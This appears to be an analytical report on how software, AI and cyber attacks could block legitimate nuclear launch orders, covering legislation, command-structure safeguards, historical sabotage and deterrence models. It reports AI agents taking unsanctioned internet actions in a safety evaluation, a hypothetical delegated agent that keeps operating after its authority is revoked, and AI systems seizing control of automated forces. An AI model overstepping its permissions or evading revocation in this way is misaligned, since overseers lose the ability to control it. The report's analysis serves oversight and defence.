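The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, would require a very senior official to approve each "high-consequence" use of military AI in writing. The Pentagon would first have to test the system under realistic conditions, train operators to override it, and prepare procedures for carrying on without it. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

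The bill defines high-consequence AI to include any use relating to NC3, but the only nuclear uses in the categories that the defence secretary must designate are selecting targets for a nuclear weapon, launching it and detonating it. A program that routes orders or defends the network would apparently need a separate designation. The secretary could make one on the ground that a malfunction might cause "major mission failure", but the bill, like most other commitments, is strictest about launching nuclear weapons.

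### How software could block a launch that a person ordered

Suppose a defensive program monitors the computers that send and receive nuclear orders. It detects unusual traffic at a launch control centre, classifies it as an attack and disconnects the centre. The traffic was a genuine launch order. The president had made the decision, officers had written the message, and a crew was ready to act on it. The program had no part in deciding whether to launch, but it prevented the launch by disconnecting the centre.

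Even a very accurate program could wrongly block a real launch order. Suppose a program examined 10,000 messages a day and wrongly blocked one in every 100,000. It would make a mistake about once every ten days, and staff would probably be pleased with it. But that error rate describes routine traffic. A real launch order might arrive during an attack, when half the network was failing and the rest was carrying far more messages than usual. The program might make many more mistakes in those conditions, and nobody could measure the rate beforehand except through exercises that imitate them.

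Requiring a person to approve every disconnection would reduce this danger but give a real intruder more time. A better compromise might be to let the software isolate routine equipment immediately but forbid it to close the last working route to any crew. Designers could go further and connect the software through a one-way link, so it could read data and warn people but not change anything.

Other writers see similar limits in the promise of human control, although they worry mostly about mistaken launches. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The interviews raised the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because new technology can make that person's information less reliable. A separate War on the Rocks article argues that keeping AI from taking independent control of the weapons does little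 to prevent unintended launches.

### Torges's argument about obedient machines

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, explains how automation could concentrate control. The article is mostly about conventional forces, but Torges looks to nuclear command for solutions because he sees it as an older version of the same problem, in which a few people control overwhelming force.

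Torges describes an army as a network of people, or "nodes". A general orders the capture of an island, and officers at each level turn that order into smaller ones until somebody steers a particular boat. The system works because people obey, but each of them can question an order that makes no sense, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. One corrupt or deceived commander therefore does not automatically control everyone below.

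Automation removes these people one layer at a time. A pilot may direct several drones instead of human wingmen who could have objected. Later, a lead aircraft may take a general instruction and direct the drones itself, and another program may direct several lead aircraft. If every layer were automated this way, one person would command a network of machines that carried out every instruction.

Whoever controlled the top would then control the force. Torges says this could be an outside attacker, an insider planning a coup, or an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. He adds that the danger grows long before all the officers are gone, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force.

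Replacing human commanders with copies of one program can make a force much easier to deceive, even if each unit is as careful as before. Suppose someone sends a false order to stand down to ten units, and each human commander has a 30% chance of becoming suspicious and checking with headquarters. If the commanders judge independently, the chance that none of them checks is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Now suppose ten copies of one program replace them, and the program also has a 30% chance of becoming suspicious. The copies receive the same message and react in the same way, so the chance that none of them checks is 70%.

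The argument has limits when applied to nuclear weapons. Human crews still launch American missiles on the president's order, and no public plan would replace them with software. Torges also writes that no single mistake or illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's militaries. That is too optimistic about nuclear command, because a US president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

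People also protect better against false orders than against missing ones. In the 2010 outage, crews could not prevent the loss of contact, but their judgement helped them isolate the fault. An automated force could lose the ability to improvise in this way, as well as the ability to refuse orders.

### Applying his safeguards to a lockdown

Torges's first safeguard, integrity of command, ensures that a force acts only on genuine orders, by authenticating messages with cryptography and hardening the systems that convey authority. Authentication would stop an intruder from sending a false order to disable weapons or disconnect a base, but not from blocking a real order. Hardening helps with both problems, so it is the more valuable part of the safeguard here.

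Containment limits how much of a force any one node can reach, and it addresses lockdown most directly. If one AI system managed communications with all 400 land-based missiles, its failure could affect all 400. If eight systems managed 50 each and had no authority over one another, a single failure should affect only 50. But Torges also warns against a shared vulnerability, and eight copies of the same model would have one. A common-cause failure could then affect all eight systems, which would undo most of the benefit of separating them. Avoiding this would require different models or, more simply, using no AI in some of the systems.

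Militaries will notice that containing a defensive program by dividing it into eight parts would make it less useful, because a program that monitors the whole network can detect an attack that looks harmless at each separate site. One way to avoid this is to let a central program monitor everything but change nothing, while local staff keep the power to disconnect equipment.

Soundness of command is about checking orders that really do come from the top. Torges suggests requiring more than one party to commit the force, or letting those lower down refuse on narrow grounds such as legality. These checks could help or harm against a lockdown. Requiring a second approval for launches would, like the Navy's second-source rule, add a message that an attacker could block. If software may refuse orders it classifies as illegal, it could block a lawful order by misclassifying it.

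The same idea works much better when applied to commands that take weapons out of service. A rule could require two people in different places to approve any instruction that disables missiles, withdraws codes or installs new software across the force. That would also make it harder for a small group at headquarters to lock out a legitimate president. A delay in approval would not prevent a launch, but it might slow the response to an emergency at a weapon site.

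Torges expects commanders to accept integrity and containment because both protect their control, and to resist soundness because it restrains them. He is probably right about launch authority, but a commander has less reason to resist requiring a second signature on a command that would disable his own forces.

### Could a supplier withdraw its model?

Companies make most of the advanced models that militaries want, which adds another way for militaries to lose access. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly about the limits the company could place on military use of its models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir.

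A supplier's power to restrict a model depends largely on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can cut off the military's access or replace the model with a different version. If the military has its own copy on an isolated network, the supplier cannot simply switch it off, but could still refuse to provide repairs and new versions, and the copy would go out of date.

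Developers can also build limits into a model by training it to refuse some requests, and a copy keeps that training wherever it runs. An operator might discover in a crisis that the model refuses a task nobody had tried before. Testing can find many such refusals but probably not all of them. A contract, by contrast, can forbid a use and give the company grounds to end the agreement, but it cannot physically stop an officer from typing a question.

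The Maven arrangement involves at least two companies, so a disagreement with either could interrupt the service. The government could also interrupt it by banning a supplier before staff had a replacement ready.

These accounts include no nuclear use of Claude. Central Command used it in a conventional campaign, and neither launch crews nor the staff who write emergency action messages are known to use it. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude, planners might have worked more slowly, but the president could still have sent a nuclear order. The dispute is evidence that the military can come to depend on a supplier, but not that a supplier can lock down nuclear weapons.

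Contractors could make the connection closer. Help Net Security reports that Lockheed Martin works with Meta on military AI. Lockheed Martin also builds several parts of the nuclear command network. There is no public evidence that any of those parts use Meta's models, but a government buyer would need to ask about every contractor's software as well as its own.

Growing integration and entrenched institutions also make military AI difficult to remove later, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025). A command post that dismissed the staff who used to do a job by hand could not return to the old method if its model became unavailable. Gillibrand's bill would require fallback procedures for degradation, strange behaviour, compromise and system failure. Its minimum requirements do not separately mention a supplier that withdraws, though a plan for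 losing the system would address much of the same problem.

### What tests of AI agents have measured

AI agents reached real outside systems without authorisation in 2026. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes an evaluation disclosed in August by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to the article, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%.

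Such behaviour was easier because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse were off. After noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

The 8% figure measures how often agents went beyond their permission, not how often they could break into protected networks, let alone disable a missile. To estimate the chance of disabling a missile, testers would need a faithful copy of the military equipment, with the same lack of outside connections, and defenders who respond. They would also have to count only runs in which the loss lasted longer than a repair would take. Only a government could build such a test, and it would probably classify the results.

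The air gaps around nuclear networks are a particular obstacle for an AI agent, which works by trying something, reading the response and adjusting. Installing the agent on a computer inside the network might not help, because a large model may need more computing power than an old military computer has.

AI could still help human attackers prepare, for example by explaining old documents and software, which would weaken the protection that the American network gets from its variety. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attack needs five separate successes. Skilled people have a 20% chance at each of the first four, and a 1% chance at the fifth, which depends on physical access. The whole attack then succeeds about once in 62,500 attempts. If AI raises the first four chances to 60% but cannot help with the fifth, the attack succeeds about once in 770 attempts. That is about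 80 times more often, but the physical barrier still keeps the chance low.

The test results also complicate Torges's picture of perfectly obedient machines, since an agent that exceeds its instructions might disconnect equipment that nobody asked it to touch. The Eurasia Review article proposes that operators should show, under stress, that they can revoke an AI system's authority everywhere it has delegated work, that independent records confirm the revocation, and that they can continue essential functions without the system.

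In its example, an operator suspends an imaginary logistics program and the screen confirms this, but a second agent that the program started keeps redirecting shipments. In a nuclear force, the equivalent might be a defensive agent that keeps links closed after an officer has turned it off. A command post could test for this by switching off all its AI without warning during an exercise and timing how long staff take to deliver a valid message to a crew.

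### Will militaries keep AI away from nuclear control?

Some writers expect AI to make command systems much easier to disable. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that systems with powerful cyber abilities could hack and take control of autonomous military AI. The danger is greatest for forces that have already replaced people with networked machines. The argument is weaker for a Minuteman squadron, where an intruder would still face old equipment, codes and human crews.

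A paper by OpenAI considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of military science into each decade. One of its examples is missile submarines, whose value depends on being hard to find. Better detection would expose a submarine to attack but would not lock it down. Still, the scenario is a reason not to assume that today's technical barriers will last as long as weapons a country expects to keep for decades. The paper does not predict when any of this might happen.

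AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues instead that leaders will not give up nuclear authority. It claims that an elected leader who proposed this would soon lose the power to do so, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". It also argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order the use of nuclear weapons.

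The AI Frontiers article also questions the attention given to war games played by language models. In one study from King's College London, models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The article attributes the publicity partly to decades of films about murderous computers. Such games may tell us something about models that give orders, but they are poor evidence about lockdown because they don't test whether a model could block an order.

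The paper's argument about leaders is persuasive for launch decisions but much less reassuring for cyber defence or message routing, where a president gives up no authority and may never learn that an office has bought the software. A leader who guards the right to launch could even welcome a program meant to deliver orders faster.

A military that kept AI out of all its own nuclear systems would avoid the danger of a shared AI component, but it could still face an enemy that used AI to attack those systems. Without AI, its defenders may also be slower to notice an intrusion, which is a fair argument for the cyber defence work that Scharre and Depp describe.

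*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers a way to reconcile the optimists and the pessimists. Militaries may be cautious with a new kind of AI because they fear mistakes, but the balance between confidence and uncertainty may be different once the technology is older. If so, the risk of a lockdown may be greatest after years of good performance, when a program has wider permissions and few people at the command post remember how to send an order without it.

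## Have states tried to disable an opponent's nuclear forces, and what would follow?

The United States planned in the 1980s to cut Soviet leaders off from their forces, and it reportedly tried to sabotage North Korean missile tests in the 2010s. There is no public evidence that any state has locked down another's deployed nuclear weapons. Both known efforts are American, but other states may have kept similar efforts secret.

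### Canopy Wing

East German intelligence obtained classified documents, allegedly from a source inside NATO, about an American programme called Canopy Wing. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) summarises the programme, drawing on an article by the historian Benjamin Fischer. The planners wanted to jam Soviet communications just before an attack to prevent a counterattack, and to destroy command bunkers with precision weapons. They also considered short-circuiting equipment with tiny carbon fibres and using computer-simulated voices to give Soviet aircraft and submarines false orders.

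Successful radio jamming would have had much the same effect as a software lockdown. The simulated voices would have fooled only crews who accepted a spoken order without a code, and it is not publicly known how the planners expected to get past Soviet authentication.

This account passed from the documents to an East German officer, then to a historian, then to other scholars. Gartzke and Lindsay call the details "sketchy" but find them consistent with other American plans at the time to attack Soviet nuclear forces. They infer that Canopy Wing was preparation for a first strike, because jamming alone would have achieved little. Soviet staff would have restored contact, expected an attack and rushed to ready their missiles. They would also have learned how the Americans had blocked their communications, so the method would probably have worked only once.

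That reasoning convincingly explains what such a plan would be good for, but it does not show that any president meant to use it. Nobody is known to have tried the measures on the Soviet network, so no one can say whether they would have worked.

Soviet leaders already feared something like it. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents East German files on Project RYaN, in which Soviet and East German intelligence worked together between 1981 and 1989 to detect signs of a surprise Western "decapitation" strike. News of Canopy Wing would have strengthened that fear. In 1979, a U.S. Strategic Air Command task group called its own warning and communications systems "fragile" and open to jamming and sabotage, according to an official history that Gartzke and Lindsay quote.

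### "Left of launch" and North Korea's failed tests

"Left of launch" is military jargon for stopping a missile before it flies. The term comes from timelines, where events before the launch appear to its left. The policy is well documented. In November 2014, for example, the heads of the US Army and Navy asked the defence secretary to give such methods a larger role in missile defence.

Much less is known about actual operations. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes against North Korea's missile programme. Many North Korean launches then failed. The Musudan, a medium-range missile, had the worst record, with only one success in eight tests in 2016. The reporters could not say how many failures the United States had caused, and they concluded that it still could not effectively counter the programme.

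Several missile experts thought engineering problems were a better explanation. The Musudan was a new type, and North Korea often launched the next one within weeks of a failure, which left little time to find the cause. If each test had a 60% chance of failing without any interference, at least seven of the eight would fail about 11% of the time, so that many failures would be unlucky but hardly proof of sabotage. An uncorrected design fault would make such a run even more likely.

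North Korea soon changed to a different engine, and in 2017 it successfully tested missiles with intercontinental range. If American sabotage did spoil the Musudan tests, it only delayed the programme. Such sabotage also differs from a lockdown, because a faulty part can ruin a test flight but does not cut a leader off from missiles already in service. Like Stuxnet, the episode is better evidence that the United States is willing to tamper with foreign nuclear equipment than that it can disable a finished arsenal.

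Other states have similar motives. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that adversaries want to get into nuclear command systems to spy in peacetime and to attack the forces in wartime. He thinks most nuclear states have some ability to do so, but stresses that remote access is hard to gain.

### Why a secret advantage cannot deter

Gartzke and Lindsay base their main argument on a difference between nuclear and cyber weapons. Nuclear weapons deter partly because rivals can see them. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases, because an enemy who knew about the missiles still could not stop them all.

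A cyber weapon usually stops working once its owner reveals it, because a description detailed enough to be believed also shows the target's engineers what to repair. A vague threat sounds like a bluff. So a state that has secretly weakened its opponent's nuclear command can use this advantage to fight a war but not to prevent one, while the opponent keeps relying on weapons that may not work.

This could lead to war in a crisis between two states. Gartzke and Lindsay treat such a crisis as a game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way first. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, starts from the same game. The figures below are invented. States A and B both want an island, which is worth 10 points to either of them. Backing down is worth 0, and a nuclear war is worth −100.

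1. At first, both nuclear forces work. A thinks there is an even chance that B will stand firm. Standing firm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 to A, and A would rather back down.
2. B expects this and puts the chance that A will back down at 95%. Standing firm is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to B. B stands firm, A gives way, and there is no war.
3. Now suppose that A secretly found a way to block B's launch orders months before the crisis. A thinks a war would cost it only 5, because B's missiles would never leave their silos. Standing firm is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to A, so A stands firm.
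4. B has noticed nothing. It still expects A to back down, so it stands firm too, and the two states go to war.

If B had known about the fault, it would have backed down, because A no longer had much reason to back down. But A could not tell B without giving B's engineers the chance to repair the fault, which would return both states to the first step.

The result in this example depends heavily on how confident A is that the block will work. If A thought there was a 10% chance of failure, its average loss from a war would be 14.5, and the expected value of standing firm would be −2.25. A would back down, as it did before the cyber attack. With these figures, A has to be about 95% sure of the block to stand firm. Few attackers could have good reason to be that sure about isolated military equipment on which they cannot test their method. The greater danger is therefore that a government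 overestimates its hackers and starts a war in which the other side still launches its missiles.

Wargames give some support to this view. In a series of games with 580 players, fear about weaknesses in their own nuclear command did not lead players directly to use nuclear weapons. Overconfidence in a cyber weapon was more harmful, because it encouraged aggressive attacks on the other side's forces. This evidence is only suggestive, because players do not face real deaths.

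Allies make the problem worse. If B had promised to defend a smaller country, that country might provoke A because it believed B's missiles protected it. A's own allies, who would not know about the cyber attack either, might be alarmed by the risks A seemed willing to take.

### What if the target finds out?

Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what would happen if B discovered the intrusion, or thought it had. B's monitoring could raise a false alarm, or A could plant false signs of an intrusion to frighten B. The table gives the outcomes they expect in a crisis.

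| What B's staff know | B's command network is sound | A has compromised B's command network |
|---|---|---|
| They have detected nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| They have detected an intrusion but cannot remove it | A can bluff B into giving way, or B may strike early | A can coerce B, or B may strike early |
| They believe they have removed it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

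B might give way if it discovered an intrusion it could not remove, because it would know how weak it was. But it could withdraw any concession once its engineers had repaired the network. Even after the repair, B would remain convinced that A had been preparing to attack.

They think the riskiest pairing is a strong cyber power against a weak nuclear state, such as the United States against North Korea. The strong state has the skill to get into the other's systems and is tempted because a small arsenal looks easier to neutralise. They wrote in 2016, when they thought North Korea had about a dozen bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them. An attacker today would have to stop more weapons, which should make it less confident.

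### Could a lockdown prevent a launch or limit a war?

There is a serious case for trying to disable an opponent's nuclear forces. If a nuclear attack were about to begin, blocking the order would save more lives than almost anything else a government could do. Unlike bombing missile bases, it need not kill anyone, and the blocked state might use the delay to reconsider. A lockdown could also stop a rogue commander if the state imposing it recognised the danger in time.

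The case for a lockdown is strongest once deterrence has already failed. Suppose a state has twelve missiles, each with a 50% chance of getting through the defences. On average, six would arrive. If a lockdown kept ten of them on the ground, the average would fall to one. Far fewer people would die, but there would still be a 75% chance that at least one missile arrived. These figures are again invented, but they show why a government might want the ability to impose a lockdown and would still be foolish to start a war because it had that ability.

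An attacker would also have to block communications early enough to stop the order, but not so early that the target had time to restore them. This would pressure an attacker planning a first strike to use the cyber attack and the missiles together, before anybody discovered the intrusion. Gartzke and Lindsay see the same pressure in Canopy Wing, which offered the United States a single opportunity. Preparing to limit a nuclear war could therefore make starting one more attractive.

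### What a state might do if it lost contact

A state that lost contact with its forces might think it was about to lose them altogether. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warn that the risk of nuclear use could rise if staff found malicious code in the command system during a conflict and judged that it could disable some or all of the nuclear forces. The president might then want to launch while the missiles still worked.

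Gartzke and Lindsay quote a similar warning from the political scientist Stephen Cimbala that a state faced with sudden gaps in its warning and response systems might strike first. They think it could equally well compromise. Both reactions are plausible, and the choice would depend on whether the government thought an attack was coming anyway.

A state can only strike early with weapons it still controls, so a complete lockdown would make an early strike impossible. A partial lockdown is more dangerous in this respect. If a third of a country's missiles stopped responding and nobody knew why, its leaders could still launch the rest and would have reason to fear losing them too. The United States reacted calmly when it lost contact with 50 missiles in 2010, but it was at peace, and those missiles were a small part of its force.

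Before contact failed, leaders could also give lower commanders the codes and the authority to launch, so that blocked messages would matter less. They could not take that authority back once contact was lost. A lockdown meant to prevent a launch could then leave the decision with a frightened commander who had heard nothing from the capital for hours.

The other option is to automate part of the response. The wargame players moved towards both delegation and automation when they feared for their command networks, and the Soviet Union had built a system with elements of both.

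### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, is a backup system for sending launch orders if an attack kills the Russian leadership. It entered service in January 1985. Soviet leaders worried that American submarine-launched missiles could reach Moscow within minutes, perhaps before the leadership could decide on a response.

The best-known part is a command rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a nuclear warhead. As it flies over the country, it broadcasts launch orders to missile units on the ground, so the orders don't depend on cables or a surviving headquarters. Engineers tested the rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986. Six tests succeeded fully and one succeeded partially.

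Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, described how it works. A senior official first has to switch it on in a crisis. It then uses seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it finds any, it checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff, the headquarters of the armed forces. If the link works and no further attack follows for some time, probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down. If the link has failed, it gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

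On this account, a lockdown alone would not trigger Perimeter, because the sensors would detect no explosion. But it would remove one of the checks. If a cyber attack had cut the link to the General Staff and a single nuclear weapon exploded on Russian territory, perhaps by accident, the bunker officers would have the authority to launch even though the leaders were alive and might have decided against it.

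Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic the system is. Colonel General Varfolomey Korobushin said in 1992 that it would launch all the missiles automatically. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich said the same year that the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, who had advised the Communist Party on defence, said in 1993 that the system had been working since the early 1980s but that somebody had to activate it by hand.

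They may have been describing different designs. Most likely, engineers designed a fully automatic version, the leaders refused it, and the military built one that left the last decision to officers in the bunker. More recent accounts mostly support this, but nobody outside Russia can check it. Nor can they find out how the sensors tell a nuclear attack from another disaster, or what Russia has changed since.

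The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation. In 2018 a former chief of staff of those forces warned that it might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Political references to the system are no more informative. In August 2025 President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move after Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded online to the "Dead Hand", Perimeter's nickname.

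Yarynich believed that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that Russia could still retaliate if the warning proved true. This is a good argument as long as the sensors and officers are reliable. The case for Perimeter as a deterrent is weaker, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and Western governments could not take it into account.

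### Would an agreement help?

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend international norms against using cyber weapons on nuclear systems, and talks between the United States and Russia. A deal between these two countries would cover most of the danger, since they hold more than 90% of the world's nuclear weapons (Cimbala, *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*). In *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* (2017), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues for a broader treaty but acknowledges that many governments prefer no rules, arguing that nobody could verify compliance and that the technology changes too fast.

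Verification is an obstacle. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but a cyber weapon is a set of files that its owner can copy, hide or delete before an inspector arrives. An inspector who looked for malicious code in the other side's nuclear network would also learn how the network was built, which would help the inspector's own side prepare an attack on it.

It is also hard to define a violation, because spies and saboteurs often need the same access. If Russia found an American program in its command network, it might not be able to tell whether the program was there to read messages or to block them. A ban on sabotage that allowed spying would be nearly impossible to enforce, and a ban on both would require governments to give up spying that could warn them of an attack.

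States could partly avoid this problem by searching their own networks and complaining if they found an intruder, so no foreign inspector would need to enter. But a complaint would reveal what the state's defences could detect, a third country might have planted the evidence, and the accused government could deny responsibility. Any program the search missed would also remain in place.

Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that even a state that gained from such an agreement would keep to it, because it would still want a way to limit the damage if deterrence failed. They suggest a more modest rule, that the president and the defence secretary should understand and approve any cyber operation against another state's nuclear command. A government could adopt this rule on its own. An unverified promise between states could still be useful, much like the US-Chinese statement on human control, if it made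 officials ask permission before accessing a nuclear network, but states should not relax their defences because of it.

A state can also discourage attacks by showing that they would fail. Gartzke and Lindsay recommend varied equipment and several communication routes, and add that the state must find a way to advertise them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff may have been attempting this when they claimed that their network has no gaps, but a rival has no reason to believe the claim, since they could make it even if the network had gaps. A public exercise in which crews received orders with the main network switched off would be more persuasive, though it would also show opponents which backup routes to study.

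### Taking missiles off high alert

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote in 2018 that nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons were ready to launch within minutes, and they wanted leaders to have more time to decide. One way to provide that time is de-alerting, or changing the missiles so that launching them takes hours or days. For example, technicians could set a safety switch inside each silo or store the warheads elsewhere.

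De-alerting would make a short lockdown less frightening. If no missile could be launched within the next few hours, half an hour without contact would not take away any of the president's options. He would have less reason to act on a false warning, and an opponent would have less reason to fear a sudden launch.

If a country took its silo missiles off alert, a long lockdown would become more harmful, because returning them to alert would take trucks, technicians, guards and working records, all of which depend on computers. An attacker could slow this work without access to the launch equipment. The country would also rely more on its submarines and on the radio links to them. Opponents of de-alerting also argue that a race to restore the missiles in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

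De-alerting is easier to verify than limits on cyber weapons. Inspectors can confirm that warheads are in a distant store, though a switch inside a silo would be much harder to monitor. But the steps that an opponent can check most easily are also the slowest to reverse and the most exposed to a fault in transport or storage. De-alerting looks worthwhile for a country with submarines at sea and several reliable ways to communicate with them, but a state with all its weapons on land would be taking a much greater risk.

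### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a government's comprehensive check of its own nuclear systems, and it needs no treaty or foreign inspectors. Such a review can lead to real changes, as it did after the Cold War, when an American commission recommended outside codes for submarine launches.

Congress ordered the latest US review in its defence act for 2022. The government has not published detailed findings, so the public cannot judge whether the reviewers tested the backups together or what has changed as a result. Because the act's wording was about unwanted use, reviewers could satisfy it without checking whether an attacker could stop a proper order.

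In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called for a new generation of reviews that take account of AI. Her NTI article, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, argues that the debate about human control of launch is too narrow, because AI is also entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice to leaders. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but she doubts that either assumption still holds. She adds that the people who build advanced AI rarely understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand AI, so a useful review would need both groups.

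Her proposal, like the act of 2022, doesn't cover weapons that fail to respond to a proper order. She defines a fail-safe review as protection against "accidental, inadvertent, or unauthorized use". The submarine codes show the harm this omission can do. Reviewers could address it by asking what would happen if the code, message or approval required by each new safeguard never arrived.

Other countries would have to take the results on trust, because a government that published its weaknesses would help attackers. Public reassurance alone would convince nobody. States could still exchange review methods, or tell each other that a review had taken place and which kinds of system it covered, without disclosing the findings.
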